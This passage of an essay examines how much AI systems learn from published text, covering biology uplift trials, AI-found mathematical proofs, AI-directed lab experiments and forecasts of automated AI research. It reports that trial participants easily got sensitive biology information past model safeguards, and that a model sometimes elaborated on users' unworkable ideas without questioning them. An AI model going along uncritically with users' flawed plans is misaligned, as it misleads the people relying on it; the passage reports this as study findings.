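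The organisers wanted to measure skill directly, because they thought that a lack of skill stopped untrained people in biology more often than a lack of knowledge. There were signs that the model helped, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The pilot was so small that a significant result was unlikely. If there were five people in each group, it would have required a difference as large as four finishing in one group and none in the other. The pilot mainly showed that such a trial was possible, and how much planning it took. In both the pilot and the larger trial, beginners lost time because of a model's wrong answers.

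### Biology on a computer

The benefit looks much larger for tasks that involve no lab work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that had expert scores, beginners with models scored higher than the experts.

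The critique *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from about 5 to 17 per cent, so beginners with models still got most of the answers wrong. Both descriptions are correct. A ratio can be large only when few people succeed without help. In the Active Site trial, 55 per cent of the internet group managed to grow cells, so even perfect advice could have raised the success rate by a factor of only 1.8. Dividing 4.16 by 1.42 therefore does not give the effect of practical skill. The two studies also used different problems and gave people different amounts of time.

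The models alone often did better than beginners who used them. The tasks involved no manual skill, so the problem was in how the beginners and the models interacted. The beginners may have asked poor questions, or rejected good answers because they could not judge them. This result is evidence for one of the explanations Hong and colleagues proposed for their own trial.

Almost 90 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, so refusals probably did not lower the results much. The study can show that models convey explicit knowledge to people who lack it, but not whether those people could then use it in a laboratory.

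### Biologists writing plans

People with doctorates in biology should be better than beginners at asking questions and spotting wrong answers. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a trial in which such people, none of them weapons specialists, had 16 hours to write a detailed plan for a difficult virology procedure. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

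The 12 biologists who used Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the 10 who used the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Plans written with Mythos Preview were also significantly better than those of people with only the internet, though that group had just six people. In an earlier trial, 10 people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group. They had four days rather than three to use their 16 hours, and with groups this small the difference may be luck.

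Every plan had critical failures, and the best plan had two. The procedure was already in the literature, so at least some of what the biologists needed was in published text. Anthropic does not say how many of the failures came from gaps in the papers and how many from facts that the model or the biologist missed, so we cannot tell from the trial how much tacit knowledge the procedure requires. Nobody carried out the plans, and Anthropic says that a large gap would remain between a perfect plan and a successful experiment, because the procedure is difficult even for experts.

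In five runs without a biologist, the model averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as the biologists who had its help. The biologists' training apparently helped little with this written task, though it might have helped a great deal in laboratory work.

In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to write plans for a hypothetical catastrophe. Graders judged that no plan both relied heavily on the model's help and was likely to succeed. They also noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a user's unworkable idea without questioning it. A supervisor who knows the field would probably stop a student at that point.

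Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to try and rate the model. Several concluded that it was most useful in the areas users knew least about. One warned that this might be an illusion, because people find it hard to recognise mistakes outside their own field. The beginners who trusted the wrong components in the Active Site trial had the same problem.

By November 2026, participants in these trials were more impressed by the models' help. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, in which biologists and other specialists used the model on two planning tasks, with 16 people on each. Thirteen people on one task and 14 on the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier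 model, Claude Opus 5.5.

These are opinions about what would have happened, and there was no group without the model to check them against. In the Active Site trial, people's beliefs about how much models would help depended partly on whether they had used one. The graders gave no plan more than three out of ten for feasibility. The specialists could evidently produce much more written work in the time they had, but it still contained what Anthropic called "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment".

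### Telling bad advice from unskilled hands

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published wet-lab trial of beginners using 2026 models. Active Site intends to repeat its trial, and Anthropic said in April that it was supporting longer studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skill. Most new evidence comes from tests of models alone. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November, describes 100 tasks in which an agent must interpret raw laboratory results, including failed experiments and ambiguous images that rarely appear in papers. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but models still fell short on some tasks.

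A test that asks an agent to interpret unclear images is closer to bench work than textbook questions are, because it takes the same sort of skill as recognising a tumour on a slide. But the agent starts with results that somebody has already collected, whereas a beginner in a laboratory decides what to photograph and what to mention.

A new trial with only the original two groups would show whether newer models help more, but not why the remaining participants fail. Finding out why would require a third group with complete written instructions checked by experts, and a fourth with the same instructions and a tutor at the bench. If the third group did much better than the model group, the models would be failing to supply knowledge that can be written down. If the fourth did much better than the third, the tutor would be providing something missing from the instructions.

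Somatic knowledge would account for only part of the tutor's advantage. A tutor might correct how a beginner holds an instrument, which takes practice, or might notice that the beginner is stirring too hard. The researchers could add the second kind of correction to the written instructions and give them to another group of beginners. After several rounds of this, the tutor's remaining advantage would be a better measure of what text cannot convey than any trial has yet produced.

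## What AI systems have achieved in mathematics and the sciences

Mathematics and theoretical computer science are the fields where an AI system should get furthest by learning from published text alone. Mathematicians work mostly with definitions, arguments and calculations, which they can write down in full. They don't need physical skills such as holding an instrument correctly or judging by eye whether cells are healthy, and their problems don't depend on unreported details like the stirring in the breast-tissue experiments. If a conjecture has a proof, that proof follows from definitions and axioms already in print, so finding it takes reasoning rather than new measurements. A proof assistant such as Lean can then check the finished proof in seconds.

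AI systems reached the frontier of both fields in 2026. In May, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) described an agent that solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recounts in *Open No More* (2026). One manuscript proves the unique games conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Fortnow's co-blogger William Gasarch writes in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that in January he expected this proof to take another 10 to 20 years.

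### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is a logic puzzle in which a computer has to decide whether a list of conditions can all hold at once. Each condition has three parts joined by "or", such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". With n variables there are 2ⁿ ways to assign true and false, so trying them all for 50 variables takes about a quadrillion checks. Researchers found faster methods, but the time these took still grew exponentially. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the hypothesis that nobody could avoid this. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), there is some number c greater than zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs, in the worst case, time

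2^(cn)

Other researchers then used ETH to argue that many further problems were hard.

OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that its model had refuted ETH, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For a puzzle with n variables and m conditions, the new algorithm takes time

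(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The first factor grows too slowly to matter. In the second, the fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows. With base-2 logarithms and a constant of 1 in the O, the exponent is about 0.66n for 2¹⁰⁰ variables, 0.13n for 2^10,000 and 0.02n for 2^1,000,000. Whatever c is, the exponent eventually falls below cn, which contradicts ETH.

The algorithm is useless in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, using the original paper's settings, that the version with this running time tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables and conditions, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. The algorithm also does not speed up every hard problem. For example, turning a travelling-salesman problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the algorithm loses its advantage.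 Fortnow also notes that the conclusions researchers drew from ETH may still be true, although they now need other support.

Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). According to the accompanying account, an internal Claude research model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, writing 14 million tokens in the process. That is perhaps 140 times the length of a long paper, which might take 100,000 tokens, and most of it was presumably intermediate working. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The paper cites 92 works, including several on the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system that is an unexpected subject for a paper about a logic problem.

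"No human input" describes only the search. People had stated the hypothesis precisely 27 years earlier, built up the literature around it, and trained the model. Less is public about how OpenAI's models worked. OpenAI said that most of its results of 6 October came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*), but it published the prompts for only ten of them (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). A prompt can contain considerable expertise, for instance by suggesting which branch of mathematics to try.

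People did much of the work of understanding the ETH result after it appeared. The website that hosts Anthropic's paper labels it as mostly AI-generated text of which people understand "some parts". Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted follow-up proofs, both choosing a simpler proof over a faster algorithm. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes an even more elementary proof that appeared a month later. OpenAI arranged for the complexity theorists Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams to study its proof.

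People also have to check that a formal proof proves the intended theorem. Gasarch explains that if someone translates a theorem into Lean incorrectly, Lean will verify a different theorem. Szeider checked the Lean statement in OpenAI's ETH proof and found that it expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

### What the proofs owe to reading

These results refute the claim that systems that begin from text cannot do frontier research. They also count against Bisht and colleagues' argument that a model trained on published work absorbs its field's consensus and so becomes unlikely to contradict it. Complexity theorists had routinely assumed ETH in their papers, yet models from two companies refuted it. Bisht and colleagues give the example of Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 saw a crystal pattern with five-fold symmetry, which an established theorem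 seemed to forbid. They think a statistical model would probably have dismissed the observation. The two cases may differ because a proof settles the matter at once, whereas Shechtman faced years of hostility over how to interpret his pattern. Bisht and colleagues make an exception for mathematics for much the same reason.

A sceptic might object that the models only combined published ideas. Gasarch jokes that AI is "merely combining known ideas", implying that most mathematicians do the same. If combining known ideas was enough to refute ETH, the literature already contained the ideas needed for a refutation, and nobody had noticed. The simpler proofs that quickly followed fit this explanation, because they suggest that people in the field could have found a refutation themselves.

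In 1986 Don Swanson noticed that one set of articles connected fish oil with blood thickness, and another connected blood thickness with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. No publication had connected fish oil with the syndrome. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) uses the case to show that new hypotheses can lie scattered across articles that no single person has time to read. Doctors would still have to test Swanson's hypothesis on patients, whereas a mathematician who connects published ideas correctly has a finished result.

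Fortnow doubts that combination will always be enough. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), posted on 4 November, he writes that settling whether P equals NP will require new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. P versus NP, which remains open, asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Fortnow admits that he has a poor record of predicting AI progress, since in 2022 he did not imagine that AI models would be finding proofs within five years. Nineteen days after his post, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved Valiant's conjecture that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic relative of P versus NP. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had considered the conjecture a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s.

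These results don't show that text alone is sufficient. Developers had also trained these models by reinforcement learning, and models can get feedback while they work. The agent that solved the Erdős problems wrote its proofs in a formal language that Lean could check. Chaudhuri reports that a much simpler agent, which alternated between writing a proof and having Lean check it, solved the same problems but cost more on the hardest ones. So a capable model needs little beyond a reliable checker, but because both agents had one, the comparison doesn't show how either would have done without it.

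In mathematics, learning from text is hard to separate from learning from feedback. A model that rereads its own argument and finds a gap has learned from its attempt without using a tool or running an experiment. A chemist has to run a reaction to find out whether it works. Being able to check work by reasoning alone may explain part of the models' success in mathematics, and reinforcement learning probably makes them much better at it.

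Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 major open problems. OpenAI reported results on 372 of them and counted 63 per cent of those as fully solved, which is about 6 per cent of the total. The model had been trained on the same text before it attempted each problem, so on the rest it presumably lacked the necessary reasoning or an idea that nobody had yet published. The rate is also low because the problems chosen were ones that people had failed to solve.

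### A proof in physics

Some problems in theoretical physics also need no experiment. OpenAI's announcement of 26 October included a proof that certain quantum field theories exist mathematically, among them the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists still have to test by experiment whether such theories describe nature.

Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* that the physicists OpenAI asked to organise the study of this proof chose to write up the result themselves and not to release the AI's manuscript. Without the manuscript, readers of their paper may find it hard to tell which parts of the argument came from the model.

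### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof

Even in mathematics, it can be hard to establish that a discovery drew only on public knowledge. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and a Millennium Prize problem asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that a flow can blow up if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The company used about 10,000 AI agents to find the proof.

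The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Live Science reported that month, in *Why would you ruin your career?*, that Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen it. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the previous two months, and OpenAI says those prompts could not have influenced its model.

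These accounts are partly compatible, because people can hear about a piece of work without seeing it. Hearing that a good mathematician thinks a method is promising could save a long search, even if no equations are shared. The Glasgow physicists gained similar encouragement from their week in Moscow. If word of this kind reached OpenAI and affected what its staff asked the agents to try, private conversation contributed to the proof. If not, the agents may have found the method from the literature and their own attempts. Lean would accept the proof in either case, because it checks whether a proof is correct, not who suggested the approach.

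Similar discoveries at about the same time are weak evidence of copying. Anthropic describes OpenAI's refutation of ETH as independent of its own, and the two companies released their proofs of Valiant's conjecture on the same day. Strong models that have read the same literature may often arrive at the same results. But Buckmaster and Alpöge clearly had a productive line of research. On 20 November they released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blow-up with no outside force, which Terence Tao discussed that month in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. That proof adds to their credibility in the dispute but does not show what OpenAI knew in September.

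Dated records of the agents' instructions, the staff's messages and the model's training data could settle much of the question, but OpenAI holds most of them. The prompts also make it harder to measure what models learn from published text alone. Researchers now type unpublished ideas into AI tools every day, and a company that trained on those conversations would be using text that was never public. OpenAI's denial covers only this case. To rule out the possibility in general, outsiders would need to know which conversations go into each model's training.

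### Experiments directed by AI systems

Machines were getting feedback from physical experiments long before language models. King and his colleagues built a robot called Adam to study what particular genes do in yeast. Adam stored its background knowledge and competing hypotheses as statements in formal logic. It chose experiments that would distinguish between the hypotheses, ran them with laboratory robotics, and used the results to revise the probability of each hypothesis. King counts it as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge this way. A later robot, Eve, used the same cycle to screen possible drugs. Adam relied on knowledge that people had written out for it rather than learning from a large body of text, so it was limited to one narrow subject.

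Language models removed much of that restriction, because they already have some knowledge of almost every published procedure. In December 2025, OpenAI reported an experiment with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio in using GPT-5 to improve a standard laboratory method for copying DNA. GPT-5 proposed changes, scientists carried them out, and GPT-5 used the results to propose more. After several rounds, the best version was 79 times as efficient as the original.

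GPT-5's first proposals could draw only on its training, while later ones could also draw on the measurements. The gain contrasts with the result of the Active Site trial, where beginners with models from the same year did little better overall than beginners without them. One likely reason is that trained scientists carried out GPT-5's suggestions competently and reported the results accurately. They supplied the somatic skill, and GPT-5 did not have to work from a confused beginner's incomplete account. The task was also easier in that the scientists started with a working method, so every change gave a higher or lower measurement than before. A beginner whose experiment fails completely learns much less from each attempt.

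In a project they reported in February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks automated most of the manual work of finding a cheaper way to make a protein outside living cells. GPT-5 designed batches of experiments, and Ginkgo's automated laboratory ran them and returned the data. Over six rounds the laboratory tested more than 36,000 reactions, and the cost of making the protein fell to 40 per cent below the previous best. This improvement is smaller than 79-fold, but it was measured against the best reported result rather than a standard method. The companies demonstrated the approach on only one protein.

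Six rounds is very few compared with the thousands of checks Lean can perform in a day. The laboratory made up for this by testing about 6,000 reactions in each round, which is practical when each reaction is tiny and a machine can measure the result. Neither project shows that a model could run a study in which each trial takes months or requires an animal. GPT-5 is also old by the standards of late 2026, so these gains are better evidence of the value of feedback than of what current models can do with it.

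In both projects, people chose the goal and a way to measure success. King thinks people are still better than machines at tacit experimental understanding and at judging which questions are important rather than merely tractable. Tacit understanding matters less when a robot does the handling, if engineers have built the necessary skill into the equipment, as they did with PCR machines. But a robot can only do what its equipment allows, and a model connected to one may never learn about an effect that the instruments don't record, such as that of ions in the local water.

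### More hypotheses than tests

Most scientists do not have an automated laboratory, and AI helps them more with reading, writing and analysis than with experiments. If AI speeds up those stages but not the experiments, testing and checking become the bottleneck, and laboratories accumulate untested hypotheses.

A laboratory can make faster progress even as its backlog of untested hypotheses grows. Suppose it thinks of five hypotheses a month and tests all five. If AI helps it think of ten and test six, it completes 20% more tests, but its backlog grows by four hypotheses a month.

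If a laboratory has more hypotheses than it can test, a model with research taste would help it choose the most promising ones to test first. But the laboratory can also favour questions that are quick to test or already have plenty of data. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers that suggests this is happening. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but AI adoption was associated with a fall of nearly 5 per cent in the range of topics that scientists studied. Productive scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, which would explain some of the difference in output but would not so easily explain the narrower range of topics.

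## What this means for forecasts of automated AI research

Most experiments in AI research run on computers, so better models can do more of the work of building the next ones, and progress could accelerate. Forecasters disagree about how soon this will happen and how far it will go, partly because they disagree about how much of what AI researchers know is missing from the text models can learn from.

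### What AI companies keep to themselves

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and the mix of text it had learned from. The company's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Developers that release their models openly, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, still describe much of what they do. But much less has been published about how the leading American companies train models now than about how they trained them in 2020.

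Researchers also learn from training runs that go wrong. In 2022 Meta published the logbook of a large run. Hardware failures forced the staff to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months. When the loss shot up, they went back to a saved copy of the model and continued with smaller adjustments to its parameters. Any team running a job of that size has reason to keep similar notes, but few have released them.

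Researchers also need a sense of which results will hold at larger scale, because they can afford many small experiments but few full-sized runs. Suppose the losses of two training methods fall with the amount of computing, C, as follows:

loss of A = 3.0 × C^−0.050

loss of B = 3.1 × C^−0.055

| Computing used | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.10 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 2.41 |
| 10,000 | 1.89 | 1.87 |

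Method A wins both of the smaller tests, but method B is better in the larger run that matters. A's shrinking lead across the smaller tests hints at this, though chance differences between runs could easily hide the trend. A company that has scaled up many ideas has a record of which small gains lasted, while a university group with less computing power may never learn this.

OpenAI had an important private result of this sort in mid-2023. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), recalls in *An Alien Mind* that a project called RLSlow first gave the company confidence that it could scale up the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Outsiders had no public proof that the approach worked until more than a year later, when OpenAI released its first such model, o1, in September 2024. Secrecy had given OpenAI a lead, but DeepSeek released a comparable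 model only four months after o1, with a paper describing how it had trained it. DeepSeek's researchers already knew that such a model was possible, just as bomb designers after 1945 knew that an atomic bomb was.

Companies still guard this knowledge closely. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in the summer and autumn of 2026, studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what was holding research back. All of this was explicit knowledge, since METR's staff had been able to write it down.

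### A company's own records

A company can train its models on its own code, logs and discussions, or let its agents search them. The limits of published text therefore restrict outsiders much more than insiders. A company's computers also record failed experiments automatically, so an agent with access to the logs can find the failures that journals leave out.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gives some idea of how much local knowledge matters. Outside contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long to complete jobs from METR's own code repositories as the staff who maintained the code. The contractors were skilled programmers, so much of the difference probably came from not knowing this code and what its owners wanted. A model that has learned only from published text starts in a similar position.

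Agents inside a company seem to be able to pick up some of this knowledge. In its September 2026 report on research at the company, OpenAI described teams that held office hours for researchers whose experiments wouldn't run. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts also fell in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel where the questions had gone. Collins's laser builders got this kind of help by telephone. OpenAI's evidence is partly anecdotal, but it is hard to see how agents could have replaced the sessions without learning about systems that no outsider can read about.

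Agents also cause people to write down knowledge they would otherwise have kept in their heads. OpenAI found that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. When a researcher interrupts an agent and tells it to try something else, the session records what the agent was doing, what the researcher objected to and how the work turned out. Cho and colleagues extracted tutors' expertise from similar records. A company with thousands of these sessions a week could collect a great deal of expert judgment without interviewing anyone.

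The record still won't include conversations over lunch about why a project is hopeless, or ideas that a researcher rejected before opening a session. It also won't contain anything that nobody at the company has discovered.

### OpenAI's figures for October

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, its report of 18 November 2026, OpenAI estimated how often agents finished the tasks that researchers gave them without any human help. It sorted some tasks by how long they would take a person and others by the kind of work:

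| Tasks | Earlier success rate | Latest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | — | 79% (August to mid-October) |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | — | 25% (August to mid-October) |

The rise in agents' success rate since March may not come entirely from better models. As EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) explains, researchers may also have changed what they delegated. Learning to avoid jobs that agents do badly would raise the success rate even with the same model, while delegating more ambitious jobs would make the improvement look smaller than it was.

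An agent that succeeds on 46 per cent of tasks might make a researcher only about 1.4 times as fast. Suppose a task would take the researcher three hours, and explaining it to the agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task by hand, so the average time is 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1 hours. With a success rate of 79 per cent the researcher would be 2.7 times as fast, and with 25 per cent only 1.1 times. These speedup estimates are too low if a failed attempt leaves something useful or can be fixed with a short hint, and too high if the researcher doesn't notice the failure.

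Success rates are higher for monitoring training runs than for writing the code that serves models to users. One might expect the opposite if unwritten knowledge were the main obstacle. Someone monitoring a run has to decide which odd readings matter, and people usually learn this by experience. Serving code belongs to a branch of engineering with a large published literature, and a computer can test whether the code runs and how fast.

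There are several possible reasons. Monitoring may depend on knowledge that is written down but not published, because the company has logs of past runs and of how staff responded to them. Serving code may depend on unrecorded quirks of the company's hardware. Writing serving code may also be harder, since a nearly correct program can still be useless, whereas monitoring only requires noticing that something is wrong. OpenAI's two figures are not enough to tell these explanations apart. The company could do so by asking staff to rate how much of the knowledge for each task was written down, then comparing tasks that take people the same time.

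Its interviews with researchers fit the usual view of tacit knowledge better. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), interviewees criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they discussed from the development of GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of continuing to have better ideas than the agents. People who work with the models every day evidently think the models' taste is poor but improving.

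### METR's tests of research skills

METR measures models by their time horizon. If a task takes a skilled person time t, it estimates a model's chance of success as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so a model with a time horizon of an hour, about the longest of any model in March 2025, completes half of the tasks that take a person an hour.

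By November 2026, public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that this figure doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually did at least as well as the skilled people who tried them.

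Models did worse where the work called for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although they were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

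The tasks where these failures occur lack quick feedback, so missing tacit knowledge may not be the only cause. Nobody can mark a million designs for AI tests the way a computer can mark a million programming problems. There is plenty to read about designing such tests, so a shortage of text can't be the whole explanation. But whether METR's staff would find a design useful also depends on what they have already tried and what they are worried about, which they may not have written down.

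OpenAI's results also imply a much shorter time horizon than METR's 27 hours. A success rate of 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours implies a horizon of a little under three hours on OpenAI's own work, about a ninth of METR's figure. That ninefold gap is similar to the gap between the contractors and METR's staff, since the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. A task that takes an experienced employee three hours might take a skilled newcomer 27, and the agents may be performing like skilled newcomers. The match could also be a coincidence, because researchers' requests are often vaguer than test questions and METR's tasks come with everything needed to solve them. If the comparison is roughly right, though, access to the company's records had not yet enabled the agents to perform like experienced employees.

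The time horizon is itself a rough measure. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the January version of the test, METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. This matters because many forecasters rely on the measure. *Against the METR graph*, a critique in Transformer, quotes one leading forecasting group calling the time horizon the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

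### How much the unautomated part matters

Suppose AI makes a share p of research work s times as fast and leaves the rest as it was. Work that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − p) + p/s, so:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. It gives the following results:

| Share of work sped up (p) | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
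|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

If AI already does 80 per cent of research work ten times as fast, making it another ten times faster on that work raises the overall speed-up only from 3.6 times to 4.8. Extending the original tenfold speed-up to 95 per cent of the work would raise it to 6.9. A small share of work that depends on unwritten knowledge can therefore limit the speed of the whole process. If choosing experiments takes 5 per cent of researchers' time and AI cannot help with it at all, research can become at most 20 times as fast.

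The formula also helps check what companies report. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, weighted by human working time, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt, under supervision. If Claude did that 26 per cent instantly and people did the rest unaided, the work would go 1.35 times as fast. Yet Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, mentions informal reports from Anthropic staff that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. By the formula, a 12-fold gain would require AI to speed up at least 92 per cent of their work.

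The two figures can be partly reconciled, because Claude also helps with tasks that it doesn't lead, and the models improved after August. But OpenAI's researchers valued their agents much less. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40 per cent of the team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical, and people may be reluctant to trade away their colleagues, but if the gain were really 12-fold, they should have been willing to give up far more. People's impressions of their own productivity are probably a poor basis for a forecast.

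The formula assumes that the mix of research tasks stays the same, but researchers will do more of whatever AI makes faster. A team whose agents can run a hundred small experiments overnight may not need to choose them so carefully, which would make the real gain larger than the formula's estimate. The formula also leaves out the work that AI can create. The day after OpenAI released its mathematical manuscripts in October, it withdrew three because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Someone has to find such errors, and most research has no proof checker to help.

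More importantly, the formula counts only time spent working. It leaves out the wait for training runs to finish and the limited number of chips. It also treats research taste as just another slow task, although researchers with better taste get more improvements from the same chips without working faster.

### Research taste and experiments in forecasting models

The AI Futures Model, from the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, does include this effect of taste. In outline, research output is:

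R = T × X(L, C)

T is research taste, and X is the number of experiments a company can run with coding labour L and computing C. Coding labour is a poor substitute for computing, so even with unlimited AI programmers, the supply of chips eventually limits the number of experiments. Better taste has no such limit in the equation, because it multiplies the value of every experiment. The model therefore has AI automating coding first, and progress speeds up much more once AI can also match the best researchers' taste. The rate at which taste improves is one of the model's most important inputs and one of the hardest to measure.

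METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions a simpler version by one of its researchers, Thomas Kwa. Kwa's version divides human labour by the share of work that AI has not yet automated, which is the same as assuming in Amdahl's law that automated work takes no time. It has no separate term for taste, which counts as part of the remaining work. Kwa made deliberately cautious assumptions and still expected AI to do 99 per cent of AI research by about 2032.

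Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, used a similar approach to work out what the study's main finding implies. METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

Models improve because companies use more computing to train them and because researchers find better methods. METR was confident that faster growth in computing had not caused the acceleration, so better methods must have. If methods had supplied half of the earlier progress, they would now have to improve three times as fast, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If they had supplied two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra then assumes that labour and computing for experiments matter equally:

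rate of finding better methods ∝ √(labour × experiment computing)

If the amount of computing stays the same, finding methods three times as fast takes nine times the labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because each improvement is harder to find than the last.

This answer depends heavily on taste. If AI helped researchers choose experiments twice as well, labour would have to supply only the remaining factor of 1.5. Since √2.25 = 1.5, labour would have to increase only 2.25 times instead of nine. Cotra's tenfold figure therefore need not mean that researchers do everything ten times as fast. It could partly reflect better choices of experiments, if the models were already helping with those, though the interviews at OpenAI suggest that this help was limited.

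METR's study was not a controlled experiment, and its estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models in the comparison. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers reported "signs of life".

The public can also do little to check the estimate. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up at less than two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, with the true figure possibly higher. After reading the private version, METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's models might already have crossed its early warning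 threshold by mid-July.

### Who expects a slowdown

OpenAI expects the work that is hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and become the main bottleneck, as Amdahl's law predicts. Research taste is an obvious candidate for that work. OpenAI says computing may become more important too. The company still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so it evidently expects to overcome the bottleneck.

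*METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, gave a different reason for a slowdown. It predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using so much of their computing power for reinforcement learning that they could no longer scale it up quickly. Time horizons were then growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. METR's November figure was still about tenfold, so there was no sign of a slowdown by late 2026.

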